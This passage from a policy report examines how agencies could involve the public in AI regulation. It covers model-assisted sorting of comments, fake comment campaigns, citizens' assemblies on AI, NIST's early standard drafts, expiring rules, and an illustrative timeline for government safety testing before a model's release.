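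Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one comment can make several points. But the choice of label affects what officials notice. A convenience store worker objected that the rule would force the shop to display a fixed number of perishable items, which would spoil. One model labelled this "inventory waste" and two labelled it "small business impact". An official who saw only the second label would know that another small business was unhappy, but not that changing one requirement might solve the problem.

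Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having a person read the comments they disagree about. With the experts' list, at least one model disagreed on 883 of the 1,260 comments, so reading all of those would save only 30% of the work. Staff could save 79% by reading only the 266 comments on which the models chose three or more categories or disagreed about whether the writer supported the rule. But they would miss any mistake that all four models shared.

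A person who sees the models' labels may also read more carefully. In a smaller test, one human reader changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' choices, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea absent from the first round. The study didn't assess whether the new labels were better. It also covered only one proposal, and newer models may do better.

Software seems more reliable at linking comments to an agency's replies. Spangher and colleagues tested their system on a 2017 telecommunications proceeding that drew about 25 million comments, and it found 88% of the roughly 1,200 links that an earlier researcher had identified. An agency could run a similar check before issuing a rule to find significant comments it had forgotten to answer. The agency would also have to fix files that software can't read, because a judge won't excuse it for ignoring a major objection in a badly scanned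 PDF. Only about 71% of the comments in the researchers' full collection were usable after processing.

Asking a model to predict the comments works much worse. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on 558 sets of federal proposals, and only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a real person had said. The models rarely opposed a proposal outright (5% of their claims, compared with 30% of people's) and seldom argued from experience. Most models agreed least often with labour unions, even when told to write like union advocates. The test included no model newer than GPT-5, so current ones might come closer. Even a better model couldn't report a factory accident that nobody had written about. Simulated comments may help officials find unclear wording in a draft, but they can't replace asking people.

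### Machine-written and falsely attributed comments

Reading faster helps less if many of the comments are fake. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted seven to five to reject proposed fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives only a few comments on an agenda item, but it had received more than 20,000 on this one through CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the comments.

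Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the letters were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. People inside the agency thought the letters had influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the result.

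Fake comments were a problem before chatbots. The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* describes the New York attorney general's findings on the same telecommunications proceeding that Spangher and colleagues used as a test. More than 9.3 million comments that appeared to come from opponents of the rule were fake, and most came from one 19-year-old student who used software to invent names. Software can group comments like these when their wording is nearly identical, and the agency can then treat them as one. But a language model can word every comment differently, so 20,000 versions of one argument could look like the work of 20,000 people.

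The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) treats the three problems in its title separately. The distinction is useful because someone who uses a model to help express an honest opinion has deceived nobody. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* recommends that agencies let people flag comments that somebody else filed in their names and ask the agency to remove them. This helps only people who find out about such comments. An agency could go further by emailing every commenter and marking the comments that nobody confirms.

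A flood of similar letters is less of a problem for an agency that looks for new arguments than for one that counts letters, because it can answer 20,000 versions of the same objection once. The California board included elected politicians, who have more reason to count letters. For a technical AI rule, the greater danger may be a few hundred long, plausible submissions with invented evidence, since staff would have to check each one.

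### Panels of randomly chosen citizens

A citizens' assembly avoids fake names because the organisers choose the participants and meet them. They invite people at random, select a group that resembles the population in traits such as age and gender, and give the members time to question experts and agree on recommendations.

Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a civic assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and carers, to reach people without a permanent address. 29 residents met for about 40 hours over three weekends. The organiser had put the number of residents at 40 in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, so some may have dropped out.

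The panel made 35 recommendations, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). It asked that people stay responsible for decisions about residents' rights and benefits, and that the county disclose when it uses AI. The county council had agreed beforehand to respond, and its members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. That is a stronger commitment than most commenters get, but it doesn't yet show that the panel changed a decision.

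The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia ran a larger panel on AI in public services. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the state invited 5,000 people, of whom 376 applied and 78 took part. Because only 7.5% of those invited applied, the panel was still partly self-selected despite the random invitations. The organisers can balance the group by age and education, but it will still lack people who are bored by AI or too busy to discuss it.

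The Swiss technical university EPFL recruited a citizens' panel from 7,000 random addresses in the country's French-speaking regions. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 people produced 20 proposals, which stressed privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL also surveyed 734 residents, which gives some idea of what people think when they haven't spent days studying the subject.

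The American and German panels each took just under ten weeks, not counting the time needed to recruit members. The German panel met on eight days between 17 April and 23 June, and the Snohomish panel first met on the weekend of 2 May and presented its report on 8 July. One company's top models usually come out about ten weeks apart, so a new panel for every release would be too slow. It would also take a lot of work, since the Snohomish residents alone gave about 1,160 hours, on top of the work of staff and speakers.

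A panel could still advise on the general rules, where its members' lack of technical training matters less. An AI expert who spoke to the Snohomish panel said the residents asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision, and whether the person affected would ever know. For frontier models, a panel could consider how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a useful product, or how much officials may keep secret. It would struggle to judge whether a particular test of hacking ability was sound.

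The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent panel in the UK. Such a panel could meet at short notice because its members would already know the basics. But over time the members would become less like the public, and companies would learn whom to lobby, so the organisers would need to replace some members regularly. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice.

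### Online deliberation and AI representatives

Online methods could reach more people in less time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model interviewed Americans about difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model asked people what they would pay attention to when giving advice, and their answers often revealed concerns shared by people who disagreed. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation, and 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their preferred value had not won.

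Edelman and colleagues propose using records like these to guide AI representatives, which would apply the public's values to new cases when there is no time for a poll. An AI representative might, for example, object to a model's release because people had said they would accept less convenience to protect hospitals from attack. The fairness result doesn't show that the representative would apply those values correctly. The public also couldn't vote the representative out, though the representative could publish its reasoning for people to challenge. A court would probably not accept a model's prediction of public opinion in place of a legally required comment period.

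European experts favour more public participation but doubt that it will happen. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 researchers, officials and others in two rounds in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. On a five-point scale, the experts rated new forms of participation in the EU, such as citizens' panels, at an average of 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. They also ranked participation last among five priorities for AI governance, though by a narrow margin. Only three of the 29 came from industry. The results are better read as the views of a small group of specialists than as a forecast, and the German example shows that a government inside the EU can organise a citizens' panel.

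One expert thought participation mattered less than having a way to use its results in decisions. Before its panel met, Snohomish County dealt with part of this problem by promising to respond. An AI agency could make the same promise and set a date for its answer.

### Publishing drafts of standards early

Late technical standards helped delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, is trying to speed up the writing of AI standards with "zero drafts".

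NIST first asks people which topics need a standard, then publishes an outline, takes suggestions and writes a full draft. After more comments and revisions, it submits the draft to a private standards body, whose committee can still change the text but starts with a detailed document that outsiders have already criticised. Anyone can comment by email without joining a committee, which should help small companies and people affected by AI.

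It is too early to say whether this saves time. NIST's web page on the project dates from March 2025, and the first full draft, on how developers should document models and datasets for the public, came out about 16 months later, in July 2026. The private body had not yet begun considering it, and NIST took comments until 16 September. At the end of July, NIST's draft on AI testing was still an outline. Dunietz, who leads the project, treats it as an open question in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* whether the process can speed up standards.

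The testing draft may remain useful for several generations of models, longer than a typical rule, because NIST doesn't plan to prescribe particular test methods. It will cover how an organisation should choose a test and interpret the results, but somebody else will have to decide what score is dangerous.

Like the drafters of the EU's voluntary code, NIST can change a draft completely after reading comments. An agency that later wanted to make the standard compulsory would normally have to go through notice and comment. The earlier work could still make that stage quicker by exposing technical mistakes before the agency committed to a proposal.

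### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Any rule about AI will become outdated, so an agency could decide in advance when to revisit it. It could give the rule an expiry date, or schedule a review and let the rule continue unless officials change it.

An expiry date forces officials to act, but it can leave them little time to learn. If a safety rule expires after two years and renewal takes 13 months, the agency has to start renewing it after 11 months. If renewal takes 30 months, as it might for a contested rule, the agency would have to start six months before the rule took effect. An expiry date could also give companies that dislike the rule more leverage in litigation, because they could defeat the rule by delaying its renewal until it expired.

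A scheduled review avoids the sudden lapse that an expiry date can cause, but officials may never carry it out, as often happens after interim final rules. As a compromise, the basic duty to test models could last indefinitely while the pass marks expire. The rule could also include a fallback that companies would like less than a timely revision, such as a longer wait before each release. Companies would then have little to gain from delaying the revision, though the agency might become too comfortable with the fallback.

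Expert support for updating rules quickly is stronger than the evidence about how well it works. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep the EU's AI Act current. Of the 18 who answered, 84% said it was important to have enough money and staff for enforcement, and 78% said the same of updates through implementing and delegated acts, which let the Commission settle or change details without a new law. The researchers mention expiry dates as an option but didn't ask the experts to rate them. Winter and Bullock recommend legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Neither work tests whether faster updates keep the public involved.

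### A timetable for one model release

An agency could combine several of these methods, as in the illustrative timetable below. The timetable assumes that Congress has given the agency the power to set safety thresholds and delay a model that fails them, which Congress had not done by early December 2026. In this example, a company plans to release one model on day 0 and the next on day 70.

| When | Step | Evidence so far | Could a lawsuit stop it? |
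| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 13 months, ending before day −30 | The agency takes comments on a general rule that sets thresholds and deadlines | Good evidence on how long rules take and that texts change, but little on whether comments make rules better | Yes, a court could suspend or cancel the rule |
| During the same period | A citizens' panel advises on acceptable risks and secrecy | Panels on AI have finished in about ten weeks, with no proven effect on a binding rule | Unlikely, because the advice binds nobody |
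| Day −30 to day −5 | CAISI tests the model | The two government reviews in mid-2026 took 13 and 18 days | Possibly, if the company disputes the power to demand access |
| Day −5 to day 0 | The company replies and the agency decides | Untested in this form | Yes, the company could ask a judge to lift a delay |
| Day 0 | The agency publishes its reasons and a summary of the results | Untested in this form | Unlikely, though people could sue for withheld records |
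| Day 0 to day 21 | The public comments on the summary, and software helps to sort the replies | Models identify support and opposition well, but not the main argument | Unlikely |
| Day 38 | The agency answers the comments and revises its test methods | Untested at this speed | Yes, if the revision amounts to a new rule |
| Every two years | The pass marks expire unless the agency renews them | Weak | Yes, a suit could delay or cancel the new marks |

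The public comments on the general rule and on the results, but has no say during the five days when the agency decides about this model. Someone who could have spotted a flaw in the tests will first see the summary on release day. Embedded evaluators could fill part of that gap.

Comments on one release are therefore most useful for the next one. The next model enters testing on day 40, so the agency has 17 days after the comment period closes to read the comments, answer them and change its methods. A 60-day comment period would end 20 days after that testing began. The short deadline favours companies and well-funded groups that can respond quickly, so the agency should keep accepting late comments and use them when the pass marks next come up for renewal.

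A contested general rule could take 30 months, long enough for the company to release about 13 models. A threshold such as "helps an untrained person break into a hospital network" would be more likely to remain useful after that wait than a pass mark on one named test. But it would be easier to dispute whether a model had crossed it, and the agency would have to explain its judgement each time.

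A lawsuit against the general rule would do the most damage, because every later decision depends on it. The agency could limit the damage by writing separate thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so that if a court struck down one, the others would still stand. A lawsuit over one model would affect only that release, and the published reasons would give the judge something to review within days.

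The revision on day 38 carries a subtler risk. Commenters might point out that CAISI gave the model only ten attempts at each hacking task, when a real attacker would make a thousand. If testers then allow more attempts, a model that passed the old test might fail the new one. Even though the change looks like a technical improvement, the company could argue that the agency had tightened a binding rule without notice and comment. The agency would be safer if its original proposal had asked the public how many attempts testers should allow, and its final rule had set a range that included a thousand.
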